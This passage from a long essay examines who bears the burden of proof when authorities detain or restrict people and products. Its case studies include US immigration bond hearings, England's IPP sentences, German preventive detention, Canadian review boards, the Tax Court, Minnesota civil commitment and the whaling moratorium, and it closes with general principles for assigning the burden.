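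In December 2025 Sunshine Sykes, a federal judge in California, ruled for a nationwide class of detainees who wanted bond hearings. She could not order hearings for the whole class, because the Supreme Court had barred lower courts in 2022 from issuing class-wide injunctions on immigration detention. The following month the chief immigration judge told immigration judges to keep following the Board's decision in *Yajure Hurtado*, on the grounds that Sykes had neither vacated it nor issued a nationwide injunction, as the lawyers' association AILA (2026) reported. Sykes vacated the decision in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Immigration Court Detention Precedent Vacated by Judge* (2026). Meanwhile, thousands of detainees petitioned federal courts individually.

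By October 2026, nine federal appeals courts had rejected the policy and two, the Fifth and Eighth Circuits, had accepted it. On 1 October the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who entered in 2005, applied for asylum in 2016 and had a work permit when officers arrested him in 2025. Joseph Bianco, the appeals judge in his case, wrote that if Congress had meant to make such a radical change, it would not have done so in an "indirect and ambiguous way", according to the Roll Call article. A victory for da Cunha would restore bond hearings for people like him, but it might not settle who has the burden of proof at them.

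### Imprisonment for public protection

From 2005 to 2012, courts in England and Wales could sentence people to imprisonment for public protection (IPP) if they had committed a serious violent or sexual offence and seemed likely to cause serious harm. Until 2008 the judge generally had to assume that an adult with an earlier conviction for such an offence was dangerous, unless that conclusion would be unreasonable.

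An IPP prisoner first serves a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment. After that, the prisoner is held only as a precaution, with no fixed end date. The Parole Board can direct release only if it is satisfied that detention is "no longer necessary for the protection of the public", so a prisoner stays in prison if the Board cannot decide whether they are still dangerous. In 2001 the Court of Appeal declared a test with the same structure, used for psychiatric patients, incompatible with the right to liberty.

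English judges have been reluctant to call this a burden of proof. But in a 1996 case about a life prisoner, Sir Thomas Bingham wrote that the Board must in the end give "preponderant weight" to protecting the public from a significant risk of serious injury. In Kaplan's terms, the test treats wrongful release as the worse error, so the Board can refuse release even when the probability of danger is well below one half. Defenders of the test can argue, as Justice Kennedy did in *Foucha*, that the state has already proved a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

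In practice, prisoners have to show that they have become less dangerous, usually by completing courses on subjects such as anger or drug use, getting favourable reports from prison psychologists and behaving well. The prison service controls access to the courses and the psychologists. In the early years it offered too few course places, so some prisoners passed their tariffs without any chance to take the courses they needed. In *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that detaining three such men without reasonable access to the courses had been arbitrary.

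A move to an open prison, where security is lighter, also gives prisoners a chance to show that they can be trusted, so a prisoner who is refused one has less evidence to offer at the next review. Between January and March 2025, the Parole Board recommended such moves for 34 IPP prisoners, and the justice secretary rejected a third of the recommendations, according to The Independent's *Secret prison documents shows government plan to tackle IPP scandal will fail*.

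Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases in December 2012 but left existing sentences in force. Courts had imposed it on 8,711 people. Webster, who writes about prisons and drug policy, reports that 5,040 of them were in prison in June 2015 and 2,544 in March 2025. By 31 March 2026 the number was 2,329, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Lord Timpson* (2026), which summarises a letter from the prisons minister. Of these, 896 had never been released and 1,433 were back in prison after a recall. Together they made up about 27% of everyone who received the sentence.

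Some had committed offences that would normally lead to a much shorter term. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *NUMBER OF IPP PRISONER RELEASES HITS 'ALL TIME LOW'* (2025) names Leroy Douglas, who had served almost 20 years for robbing somebody of a mobile phone. Others had committed far more serious offences. In mid-2025, 42% of the never-released prisoners were serving the sentence for sexual offences and 31% for violence against the person. The Prisoners' Advice Service also reports that at least 94 IPP prisoners had killed themselves in custody.

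The Ministry of Justice answers critics by saying that the Parole Board has repeatedly found nearly all of the never-released prisoners too dangerous to release. But the Board must refuse release both when it is convinced that a prisoner is dangerous and when it is merely not convinced that the prisoner is safe. Goyan made the same distinction when he refused to approve cyclamate. The Board is plainly convinced that some of these prisoners are dangerous, but the number of refusals does not show how many.

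A released prisoner is still serving their sentence on licence, under supervision and conditions, and the probation service can recall them to prison. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Prisoners* (2026), recall requires an assessment that the person may no longer be safely manageable in the community, with evidence of behaviour like that around the original offence. It does not require a new offence, and in the year to March 2025 only 26% of recalls were associated with a charge of a further offence. Yet a recalled prisoner normally has to satisfy the Parole Board again before being released.

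Parliament's justice committee has recommended resentencing everyone still serving an IPP sentence. Successive governments have refused, saying this would release dangerous people without supervision. In 2025 an expert panel convened by the Howard League, a prison-reform charity, proposed that the Board should instead use each prisoner's next review to set a release date within a two-year window, The Independent reported. The Board would then decide when to release the prisoner and what needs to happen first, and would no longer refuse release simply because it was in doubt.

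### Burdens that move with time

A short detention may be reasonable while an authority gathers evidence. The longer the detention lasts, the more it harms the detainee and the more time the authority has had to investigate. Some legal systems therefore change the burden of proof after a certain period.

In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered people the government had ordered deported but could not remove. Kestutis Zadvydas was born in a camp for displaced people in Germany, apparently to Lithuanian parents, and neither Germany nor Lithuania would take him. The statute set no express limit on how long the government could hold him, and the regulations required him to prove that he was not dangerous. To avoid a constitutional problem, the Court read the statute to allow detention only for a reasonable time.

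For the first six months after a deportation order, detention is presumed reasonable. After that, the detainee can give "good reason to believe" that deportation is not significantly likely in the reasonably foreseeable future. The government must then rebut this with evidence or release the detainee under supervision. The detainee's burden of production is fairly light, and a letter from an embassy refusing to issue a passport might meet it.

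In *Zadvydas*, the Court changed what a detainee has to show as well as the burden of proof. Hernandez-Lara had to prove that she was harmless, whereas a detainee under *Zadvydas* has to raise doubt about whether another country will accept them, which is much easier to document. Except in special circumstances, the government cannot answer by showing that the detainee is dangerous. But a detainee is not guaranteed release after six months, and someone whose country is slow to process travel papers may be held longer.

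The Supreme Court has declined to extend this approach. In *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), it held that section 1226(a) does not require hearings every six months at which the government must justify detention by clear and convincing evidence. In 2022, it refused to read a similar hearing requirement into the statute at issue in *Zadvydas*. Neither decision settled what the Constitution requires.

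Some appeals courts have since found that the Constitution limits detention without bond, which the law requires for immigrants with criminal records. In *German Santos v. Warden* (2020), the Third Circuit held that once such detention becomes unreasonably long, the government must prove danger or a risk of flight by clear and convincing evidence. The Second Circuit also requires a bond hearing in these cases. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the Second Circuit's ruling in *Genalo v. Black*, which involves two lawful permanent residents, one held for seven months and the other for 21 (Arthur, 2026, *SCOTUS to Hear 'Mandatory Detention' Case on Criminal Aliens in Removal Proceedings*).

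It is harder for a detainee to shift the burden of proof by showing that detention has been "unreasonably long" than by showing that it has lasted six months. The detainee has to argue about the length of the detention in federal court, and most detainees have no lawyer. With a fixed period, the detainee only has to count the days, though the rule is cruder because some cases take longer for good reasons.

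German courts can order that dangerous offenders be held in preventive detention after they finish their prison sentences. During the first ten years of detention, section 67d(2) of the Criminal Code requires the court to suspend it if the court expects that the person will not commit further serious unlawful acts. If the court cannot form that expectation, the detention continues. After ten years, section 67d(3) requires the court to end the detention unless there is a danger that the person will commit serious offences that gravely harm victims physically or psychologically. A court in doubt about that danger must end the detention, and a risk of further thefts or frauds would no longer be enough to continue it.

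Until 1998, a person's first period of preventive detention could not last more than ten years, however dangerous the person was. Parliament then replaced this limit with the ten-year rule, even for people already detained. A man known as M. completed his ten years in 2001, but the German courts kept him in detention because they found that he was still dangerous. The change in the burden of proof did not help him, since the courts were not in doubt. In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour because Germany had extended his detention retroactively.

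Britain recently moved the burden of proof for people on imprisonment for public protection (IPP) licences. Under the old rules, a person had to wait ten years after first leaving prison before asking for the licence to end, and the Parole Board had to be satisfied that it was no longer necessary to protect the public. The Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 cut the wait to three years for most people and requires the Board to end the licence unless it is satisfied that the licence is still necessary to protect the public. If the Board keeps the licence in force, it ends automatically once the person has spent two more years in the community without a recall.

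The automatic rule took effect first, on 1 November 2024, and ended the sentences of 1,742 people that month without anyone having to prove anything about them. According to the Prison Reform Trust's *Modest but welcome progress in the long journey for IPP reform*, 2,885 people were on licence in September 2024 and 1,376 three months later, a drop of 52%. The three-year review and its presumption followed in February 2025. By July 2026 the total fall was more than two-thirds, according to a ministerial letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026).

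Most of the decline therefore came before the Parole Board began applying the presumption. The two rules are not directly comparable, because the automatic one cleared a backlog of people who had lived in the community for years. But it did so without any hearings, and a presumption can only help people whose cases reach the Board.

The minister also reported that recalls fell by 31%, from 619 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, but there were far fewer people left to recall. The rate rose from about 21 recalls for every 100 people on licence in September 2024 to about 31 for every 100 on licence at the start of 2025. It probably rose because the automatic rule took the people who had gone longest without trouble off licence. Those who remained were more likely to have been released recently, and a recall restarts their two-year period.

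The 2024 Act did not change the release test for people in prison. The Parole Board must still detain somebody who has never been released if it is in doubt about them, even though the same doubt would require it to end the licence of somebody who has been out for three years.

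## Does moving the burden change how many restrictions end?

Ana Ruth Hernandez-Lara lost her first bond hearing and won her second. The judge was the same and the evidence was much the same, but she won because the burden of proof had moved to the government. Her case shows that the burden can decide an outcome, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers need a place where the burden moved for everyone at once, and a way to estimate what would have happened there without the change. The best test so far comes from the Boston immigration court.

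### The Boston order

In the class action *Brito v. Barr*, federal judge Patti Saris ruled on 27 November 2019 that the government must justify detention at bond hearings for people held in Massachusetts. From 13 December it had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, or risk of flight by a preponderance of the evidence. Saris also told immigration judges to consider how much bond a detainee could afford and whether alternatives to detention, such as GPS monitoring, would be enough.

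Lawyers expected a lot from the order, and the first reports were encouraging. In January 2020, The Intercept published an example from Matt Cameron, a Boston immigration lawyer. Before the order, Cameron could not obtain the police report on a client's 1994 shoplifting case, and the judge denied bond. After it, the government could not find evidence of a shoplifting conviction, and the judge granted bond. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the case, thought more people were getting bond, often in lower amounts, but called the evidence "early and anecdotal".

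DeMattee, Ludsin and colleagues tested this with court records in *The Burden of Proof in Immigration Bond Decisions*. Comparing Boston before and after the order would not have isolated the order's effect, because bond rates also change for other reasons. The average court was also a poor comparison, because Boston's judges generally granted bond in 20% to 45% of hearings each week, while the average elsewhere was regularly above 40%.

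The researchers used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison court out of real ones. They looked for a weighted mix of other courts that tracked Boston closely before the order, then kept the weights fixed and followed the mix afterward. None of the courts in the mix had received such an order, so any gap that opened between Boston and the mix is an estimate of the order's effect. For the bond rate, the best mix was 49% Jena, Louisiana, 48% Tacoma, Washington, and 3% Adelanto, California. For the number of cases, it combined seven courts in five states.

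The data covered about 72,000 bond decisions in 24 courts, including Boston, from 38 weeks before the order to 13 weeks after it. The period ended on 13 March 2020, when President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19.

Bond grants did not rise. Boston's grant rate was above that of its synthetic control in December, which fits what Cameron saw, but was mostly below it from January. The number of bond decisions was also below the synthetic control's for much of the winter.

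To test whether the order explained these gaps, DeMattee and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the other 23 courts as if it had received the order. No synthetic court matches its real counterpart perfectly, so they measured how much worse each match became after the order. If the order had affected Boston, its match should have worsened far more than the others. For the bond rate, Boston's squared error grew by a factor of 2.2, but the errors of six courts that had not received the order grew more. Boston ranked seventh of 24, and a court picked at random would rank at least that high 29% of the time. For caseload, Boston's error grew by a factor of 1.2 and it ranked tenth. A court picked at random would rank at least that high 42% of the time.

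The drop in Boston's caseload was statistically significant in two weeks, at P = 0.042. That is the smallest P-value possible with 24 courts (1/24), and it means only that Boston had the largest drop of any court that week. Across 13 weeks and two outcomes, chance would produce about one such result.

### How the bond rate can fall while fewer people stay in jail

The bond rate could have fallen even if the order had worked. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people for deportation, makes the first decision about bond, and an immigration judge reviews its refusals. If ICE expects to lose weak cases, it may stop bringing them. The judge then sees fewer harmless people and grants bond less often.

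DeMattee and colleagues set this out in a model. Let π be the probability that a person should be detained, λ the probability that ICE refuses bond to a harmless person, and q the probability that the evidence against a harmless person nevertheless looks strong. ICE always refuses bond to dangerous people, and the evidence against them always looks strong. When a judge sees strong evidence, the probability that the person should be detained is:

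π / (π + (1 − π)λq)

The judge refuses bond if the probability that the detainee is dangerous exceeds the standard of proof, which, in the model, follows from the harms of the two errors, as it did in Kaplan's. Moving the burden raises the standard. But if ICE responds by lowering λ, the probability rises too, because strong-looking evidence is then less likely to concern a harmless person.

Suppose ICE arrests 100 people, of whom 40 are dangerous, and the evidence looks strong against 40% of the harmless ones. At first ICE refuses bond to 50 of the 60 harmless people. A new order then requires the judge to be 75% sure that a person is dangerous. In the last column, ICE responds to the order by refusing bond to only 15 harmless people.

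| | Before the order | Only the judge responds | ICE responds too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the judge reviews | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| Probability of danger if evidence looks strong | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Judge grants bond | 30 (33%) | 90 (100%) | 9 (16%) |
| People still detained | 60 | 0 | 46 |

The middle column is extreme because the model allows only two kinds of evidence, strong and weak. In the last column, the bond rate halves, yet 14 fewer people are in detention, all of them harmless.

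The bond rate alone is therefore a poor measure of success. Caseload is more informative because it should fall if ICE is releasing people earlier. Boston's caseload may have fallen, but not by enough to stand out from the other courts. The researchers conclude that the fairest reading is no effect on either ICE or the judges.

### Why Boston may not have changed

The researchers also interviewed immigration lawyers, who doubted that the judges had changed how they decided. One said that judges recite "these magic words" about clear and convincing evidence and then detain the person anyway. Nobody can observe a judge weighing the evidence, so nobody can easily tell whether a judge who names the right standard of proof has applied it. The immigration statute bars federal courts from reviewing a discretionary decision to refuse bond, and lawyers said this left them little recourse once a judge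 had completed the required analysis.

Immigration judges also had reasons to refuse release. If a judge releases someone with an old drunk-driving arrest and that person later has an accident, newspapers may report it. Psychiatrists in Albany faced the same risk in the 1970s. Immigration judges also work for the attorney general, whose department introduced quotas for them in October 2018, under an administration that wanted more detention.

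Some of what the lawyers said counts against the researchers' model. ICE lawyers advance their careers by gaining trial experience, so they had a reason to keep arguing cases they expected to lose.

DeMattee and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the judges did not comply with the new rule. They doubt that the judges were already following it before the ruling, since the official practice manual told them to put the burden on the detainee. They also doubt that the judges were unaware of such a prominent ruling. Most detainees have no lawyer, which could have stopped them from using the new rule, but the Boston lawyers were also disappointed with their own clients' results.

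Another possibility is that the judges complied but were rarely in doubt. One lawyer said that a long criminal record makes a judge feel that a person is not safe, whoever has the burden. A judge who is convinced that someone is dangerous will refuse bond under either rule.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Before the order, Boston's judges made only about 50 bond decisions a week, so chance could move the weekly rate up or down by about 13 percentage points. The pandemic cut the data off after three months. By then only judges appointed under Republican presidents were deciding bond cases in Boston, and a different group might have responded differently. The bond rate also doesn't measure the size of the bonds. If judges granted bond as often as before but set amounts that more people could pay, more people would have gone home.

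Even the starting rate of release depends on how it is counted. The Intercept reported figures from Saris's ruling showing that judges in Boston and Hartford denied bond in 41% of decided cases between November 2018 and May 2019. That suggests a considerably higher release rate than the study's data show for Boston.

The study is better evidence against a large, lasting rise in bond grants than against any effect at all. It is also compatible with what happened to Hernandez-Lara. A federal judge had ordered a new hearing specifically for her, so the immigration judge could expect the federal judge to take an interest in the result. Her case was also unusually strong, because the government had little evidence against her except the Red Notice.

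### Canadian review boards after Winko

Canadian review boards became noticeably more lenient after *Winko* (1999) required them to discharge patients in cases of doubt. Department of Justice Canada's *The Review Board Systems in Canada* compares the results of first hearings for people found not criminally responsible:

| Result of first hearing | Before 2000 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute discharge | 10.0% | 15.3% |
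| Conditional discharge | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Detention | 56.0% | 46.8% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each group had more than 3,000 hearings. Researchers in Ontario also found a statistically significant increase in the number of absolute discharges after *Winko*, though they warned that other factors could have contributed.

Neither comparison has an equivalent of the synthetic court. *Winko* applied throughout Canada, so there is no unaffected province to compare against. The patients and their treatment may also have changed, and a 1997 amendment let boards make psychiatric treatment a condition of discharge if the patient consented, which they could not do before. Department of Justice Canada reports that the share of conditional discharges requiring treatment rose from 62% to 80%. A board that can require medication has less reason to detain, so the amendment may explain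 part of the move from detention to conditional discharge. It does not explain the rise in absolute discharges, which carry no conditions.

*Winko* also required more than a trivial danger, so boards may have discharged some patients because the danger was too slight rather than too uncertain.

Another team examined the files of 592 people who had received absolute discharges in British Columbia, Ontario and Quebec, about half of them in the three years before *Winko* and half in the three years after. Substance abuse disorders were more common after the ruling, but the team found few other changes and no significant effect on outcomes. Practice differed more between provinces than between the two periods. These findings suggest the ruling had a modest effect, since the discharged group should have changed more if boards had begun discharging many patients they once considered too risky.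 However, the sample included only discharged patients, so it cannot show whether boards were discharging a larger share of patients.

Canada still gives better reason than Boston to think that a new burden can change results. Its boards are independent of the prosecution, and patients can appeal to a provincial court of appeal, so a board that recited the new test without applying it would risk a reversal. Boards must also hold hearings even when the patient doesn't request them.

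### The United States Tax Court

In 1998 Congress moved the burden of proof in many tax disputes from the taxpayer to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A tax assessment is not a precautionary restriction, but the reform is a useful comparison because it moved the burden of persuasion and left most of the burden of production with the taxpayer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*, the IRS has the burden on a factual issue only after the taxpayer introduces credible evidence about it.

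Janene Finley and Allan Karnes studied Tax Court decisions ten years later and found that the change had not meaningfully affected outcomes. Buchanan (2013), in *The Burden of Proof and Tax Law*, thinks this was predictable. The standard in tax cases is a preponderance of the evidence, so the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and in many disputes it is far from balanced. If a taxpayer claims to have given $80,000 to charity, the records will normally show whether the money went to a qualifying organisation. Even in a less clear case, where a man with hay fever tried to deduct the cost of having his lawn mowed as a medical expense, the court had little difficulty refusing the deduction.

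Buchanan is probably right that civil cases that close are too rare to affect the totals, but goes too far in saying that no real case is that close, since *Schaffer* was.

The burden of production, the duty to produce evidence, is the part of the burden of proof that matters most. Buchanan points out that if the IRS had to disprove every deduction, a taxpayer could claim $50,000 in unreimbursed expenses and the government would have no practical way to show that the taxpayer had not spent the money. Taxable incomes would quickly fall to zero. Congress left this duty with the taxpayer for that reason.

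*Thumbs Up on No Income Even When IRS Serves up 1099 DIV* reports that most tax practitioners think the shift achieves little in actual disputes, but some disagree. Shifting the burden might help a taxpayer who would otherwise have to prove a negative, such as not having received a dividend that a company reported to the IRS. The taxpayer can offer only a denial, and the IRS often has only the company's form. In one such case, *Ebert*, the Tax Court believed the taxpayer, so it did not need to decide who had the burden.

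### Minnesota's sex offenders

The Minnesota Sex Offender Program holds people whom courts have committed as sexually dangerous, usually after they have finished their prison sentences. On paper, its release rules favour them. Under Minnesota Statutes, a person seeking discharge need only present a prima facie case, as under Washington State's guardianship law. Anyone opposing discharge must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the panel should refuse it. Opponents already bore the burden of proof in 2005.

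By June 2015 Minnesota's civil commitment program had operated for more than 20 years and held about 714 people. It had never fully discharged anyone, and only three people had left on provisional discharge, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Karsjens v. Jesson* (2015). Wisconsin, a similar state, had fully discharged 118 people since 1994 and put about 135 on supervised release. Nobody at the trial disputed that some people in the Minnesota program no longer met the criteria for commitment.

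The state's burden of proof did not help committed people because it applied only at the end of a long process. They first had to petition a special review board, then ask a judicial panel to reconsider the board's recommendation, and then produce enough evidence for the case to proceed. In one case that later reached the Minnesota Court of Appeals, the panel heard the petitioner's witnesses and dismissed the petition before the state had to prove anything.

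A court committed Kirk Fugelseth in 2003 for sexual offences against children. He petitioned in January 2013, the review board made its recommendation in November 2016, and the panel ordered full discharge in July 2017. By then he had spent years in an unlocked unit and made regular trips into the community without incident, which gave him evidence that people in the secure buildings could not easily get.

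The two psychologists at Fugelseth's hearing largely agreed about the risk. One estimated a 15.2% chance that he would reoffend within five years, and the other, called by the state, estimated 12.7%. They disagreed about whether he should leave with or without supervision. The panel found that the state had not proved that he was still dangerous or still needed inpatient treatment. On appeal, the state conceded that it had no evidence that could prove he needed inpatient treatment (Minnesota Court of Appeals, *In re the Civil Commitment of Kirk Alan Fugelseth*). The burden mattered a good deal here, because a panel that required Fugelseth to prove himself harmless could have pointed to a lifelong diagnosis of paedophilic disorder. In a later case, the Minnesota Supreme Court likewise upheld a provisional discharge finding because the state had not met its burden.

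The Minnesota Sex Offender Program has released many more people since the 2015 trial. Its *Client Statistics* (2026) lists 52 full discharges and 160 provisional ones by October 2026. A change in the burden of proof cannot explain the increase, because the Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) was still applying the same two-stage rule.

The lawsuit may have mattered more. The district court ruled the whole scheme unconstitutional in 2015. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 2017, but by then the program had come under heavy scrutiny. In August 2016, a panel ordered the first unconditional release, and the state's human services commissioner chose not to appeal despite a state legislator's objections, Prison Legal News reported. More people had probably also reached the later stages of treatment. But courts have kept committing new people, and the program's facilities held 758 people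 in October 2026, more than at the time of the trial.

### The whaling moratorium

Minnesota's committed offenders could at least win release by proving the right facts. Countries that want to resume whaling might prove their case and still be refused, because the decision depends on a vote.

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that sets catch limits for whales, voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The suspension was meant to be temporary, and the Commission promised to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider new catch limits. Its scientists spent years designing the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates a catch limit from surveys of the whale population and records of past catches. The limit is lower when the population estimate is less certain, and it is zero for a depleted stock. The scientists tested the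 procedure in computer simulations in which the surveys were biased or the population behaved unexpectedly.

In effect, the procedure put a burden of production on whaling countries, which would have to survey a stock before hunting it. It also specified what evidence would be enough, which cyclamate petitioners never had specified for them. But in 1993 the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, and the chairman of its scientific committee resigned in protest. In 1994 the Commission accepted the procedure in principle but would not use it until members had agreed on inspectors and other controls. Talks on these controls broke down in 2006.

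Changing a catch limit requires three-quarters of the votes cast, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting members can keep the moratorium in force without giving a scientific reason. Some object to killing whales at all, and no survey could answer that objection. In 2006 the Commission declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but the moratorium continued because a simple majority could not end it.

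The voting rule is not always the obstacle. Japan's 2018 proposal to return to limited commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27, so it would have failed under simple majority rule too. Japan left the Commission the next year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### When the burden matters

The burden of persuasion can affect only cases that somebody brings, that get past the production stage and that leave the reviewer in doubt. Suppose an authority has 100 restrictions in force. Forty of the people affected ask for a review, 30 of them produce enough evidence for a full hearing, and the reviewer remains unsure about ten of those cases. Moving the burden can end at most ten restrictions, and fewer if the reviewer keeps deciding doubtful cases the old way.

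In Minnesota, most potential releases failed before the final hearing, so automatic reviews would have helped more than an even heavier burden on the state. Few Tax Court cases were in doubt under the preponderance standard, and the English judges in *R (H)* expected their ruling to have little effect for a similar reason. In Boston, the standard for danger was high enough to leave many cases in doubt, but higher courts had almost no way to check how judges applied it. The Canadian boards had automatic hearings and courts above them, and their reform is the only one of the three with a visible rise in releases. There are too few cases to treat this pattern as more than a reasonable guess.

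Arithmetic based on hearing statistics leaves out people whom an authority releases, or never restricts, because it expects to lose a hearing. To measure the full effect of moving the burden of proof, researchers would have to count everyone under restriction before and after the change, including those who never asked for a review.

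## Who should bear the burden in general?

Someone has to bear the burden of proof, even if it rarely decides a case, and courts have assigned it for different reasons. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. In *Schaffer*, it put the burden on the party seeking relief. The First Circuit considered which party could obtain the evidence. Each of these reasons rests on a more general principle, and arguments from liberty and from incentives are just as common. All five principles are plausible, but they often lead to different answers.

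### The side with less to lose

Some mistakes are unavoidable when the evidence is unclear, so the burden of proof should fall on the side that a mistaken ruling would hurt less. This is the idea behind Kaplan's formula.

Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone don't justify a high standard of proof in criminal trials, though people often give them as the reason. His objection is that higher stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and doubling both losses leaves their ratio unchanged. He compares courts with a sensible doctor, who would consider how much an operation helps people who have the disease, how much it harms people who don't, and how likely the patient is to be in each group. The doctor wouldn't recommend every operation, however dangerous, to anyone with a better than even chance of having the disease.

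Kaplow applies this reasoning to licences and other decisions about future conduct. Refusing a harmful applicant prevents the harm but loses the applicant's gain, so the net benefit is the difference between the two. Refusing a harmless applicant only loses the gain. Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants are harmful, that each of those would do 10 units of harm, and that every applicant would gain 1 unit from a licence. Refusing a harmful applicant then produces a net benefit of 9 units, while refusing a harmless one loses 1 unit, so the authority should refuse anyone whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the authority knows nothing about an applicant, that probability is 0.2, and it should refuse the licence. To get a licence, the applicant needs evidence that is at least 2.25 times as likely to come from a harmless applicant as from a harmful one.

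If each harmful applicant would do only 2 units of harm, the threshold rises to 0.5. The unknown applicant should now get the licence. To refuse, the authority would need evidence at least four times as likely to come from a harmful applicant as from a harmless one. Changing the size of the harm therefore moves the burden from one side to the other.

But the two sides often disagree about this number, and they may not even agree that both losses exist. The U.S. government, for example, denied that anyone in deportation proceedings could be wrongly detained.

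A reviewer often needs only a rough ratio between the harm of wrongful release and the harm of wrongful restriction. If the probability of danger is 0.4, the restriction should stay whenever wrongful release is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongful restriction. If the authority says it is ten times as bad and the applicant says twice, the restriction stays on either figure. But if the applicant says the two are equally bad, that figure would lift the restriction, so somebody has to decide who is right. A legislature or a high court can do this once for a whole class of cases, as *Addington* did for civil patients. The dispute then takes place before anyone knows which patients will benefit from the answer.

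### The side with the evidence

Producing evidence costs money, and a party that already has the evidence can usually present it for less. Everyone is better off when a reviewer can learn the same facts at a lower cost, so the party with cheaper access should have to produce the evidence.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows that the best place for the burden depends on which party the evidence is likely to favour, as well as on who has easier access to it. In the model, both parties know what the evidence shows, and either can present it to the court at some cost. The party with the burden of production presents the evidence if it is favourable and otherwise gives up. The other party never presents anything, because it wins by default if the evidence is in its favour. The right party wins wherever the burden lies, so only the cost differs. The expected cost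 of giving a party the burden is that party's cost of presenting the evidence multiplied by the probability that the evidence supports that party.

Suppose one in ten restricted products is dangerous, proving danger costs the authority $300,000, and proving safety costs the maker $100,000. If the authority has the burden, it pays $300,000 in a tenth of cases, for an average of $30,000. If makers have it, they pay $100,000 in nine-tenths of cases, for an average of $90,000. The authority should have the burden even though its evidence is three times as expensive, because it will seldom need to present any.

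Hay and Spier use this to explain why plaintiffs normally have to produce the evidence in civil cases. Most people obey the law, so most accusations would fail if the facts were known, and making every defendant prove innocence would be wasteful. The same reasoning explains the exceptions. A surgeon who left an instrument inside a patient may have to show that the operation was careful, because careful surgeons almost never do this. A debtor who claims to have paid has to prove it, because keeping a receipt is easy.

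In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Christopher Weeramantry based the burden of proof on access to evidence. In 1974 the Court had ended New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests in the Pacific because France undertook to stop testing in the atmosphere. When France planned underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. It refused by 12 votes to 3 because only new atmospheric tests would affect the basis of its earlier judgment. Weeramantry wrote that New Zealand had supplied what evidence it could, but France had the actual information. France could have carried out an environmental impact assessment, and if this had confirmed that the tests were safe, New Zealand would have lost. On radioactive waste in the sea, he thought that once somebody shows that a danger is reasonably possible, those who call the activity safe must prove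 that it is.

The party with the evidence may hide or alter it. Hay and Spier set this problem aside by assuming that the court sees either all of the evidence or none of it. They suggest that if one party presents only the parts that help its case, the other will supply the rest. That would not have worked at Hamaoka, where Chubu Electric's employees chose which seismic waves the regulator saw.

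A party with something to hide has a reason to hide it under any rule. A company can win by keeping quiet if the authority has the burden of proof, but if the company has the burden, it has to falsify something, which is riskier and leaves traces. The authority can also require tests by independent laboratories or inspect the raw data. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) models lawsuits in which the parties may distort the evidence. It finds that the preponderance standard can still give people the right incentives to be careful if courts also exclude some kinds of evidence, although worse outcomes are possible under the same rules. The risk of distortion is therefore a reason to control how the company produces its evidence, and only sometimes a reason not to require any from it.

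### Whoever limits liberty

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the only good reason to coerce a competent adult is to prevent harm to others. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he wrote that those who want a restriction should have the burden of proof. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) likewise starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, so legislators should leave people free to do something unless there is a special reason to forbid it. The argument is that liberty is valuable to people whatever they choose to do with it, and that anyone who takes away something valuable owes the owner a reason. Uncertainty about whether someone is dangerous is a weak reason, because it applies to nearly everybody.

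Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, compared making manufacturers prove their products harmless to demanding that a newborn baby prove it will never become a serial killer. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) quotes the comparison as an example of exaggeration. The comparison is a strong argument against detaining people on suspicion but a much weaker one against restricting sweeteners, because a chemical doesn't have a baby's claim to be left alone.

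Mill did not extend his principle to companies. He considered trade a social act, which society may in principle regulate because selling to the public affects other people. He objected to bans on the sale of poisons because they interfered with the buyer's liberty, but he accepted a label warning of the danger, like the one Congress later required for saccharin.

A defender of the liberty principle can therefore still apply it to products by appealing to the liberty of their users. Diet drinks mostly endanger the people who drink them, and adults who know about the risk can decide for themselves whether to take it. This argument fails if buyers don't know about the risk, and it doesn't apply to a nuclear plant, whose neighbours have not agreed to the risk. The presumption in favour of liberty is strongest for detainees, weaker for products whose users understand the danger, and weakest for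 activities that endanger bystanders.

Even for people, the presumption is not absolute. Feinberg thought that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before a legislator may forbid the conduct. The authority still bears the burden of proof, but it may have to prove only a risk of harm.

### Whoever would change things

American administrative law generally puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new rule or order. The reasoning is that people have built their plans around existing arrangements and know from experience roughly how well they work. A change is sure to have drawbacks, while its benefits are uncertain, so whoever wants it should show that it is worthwhile.

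This principle puts the burden of proof on opposite sides before and after a precautionary restriction begins. The day before the FDA took cyclamate off its exempt list, the FDA was proposing the change and would have had to justify it. By the next day the burden had moved to Abbott, which now wanted the change, although the evidence of tumours in rats was the same. An authority that cannot prove danger could therefore impose a provisional measure, wait, and then demand proof of safety from anyone who wants to end it.

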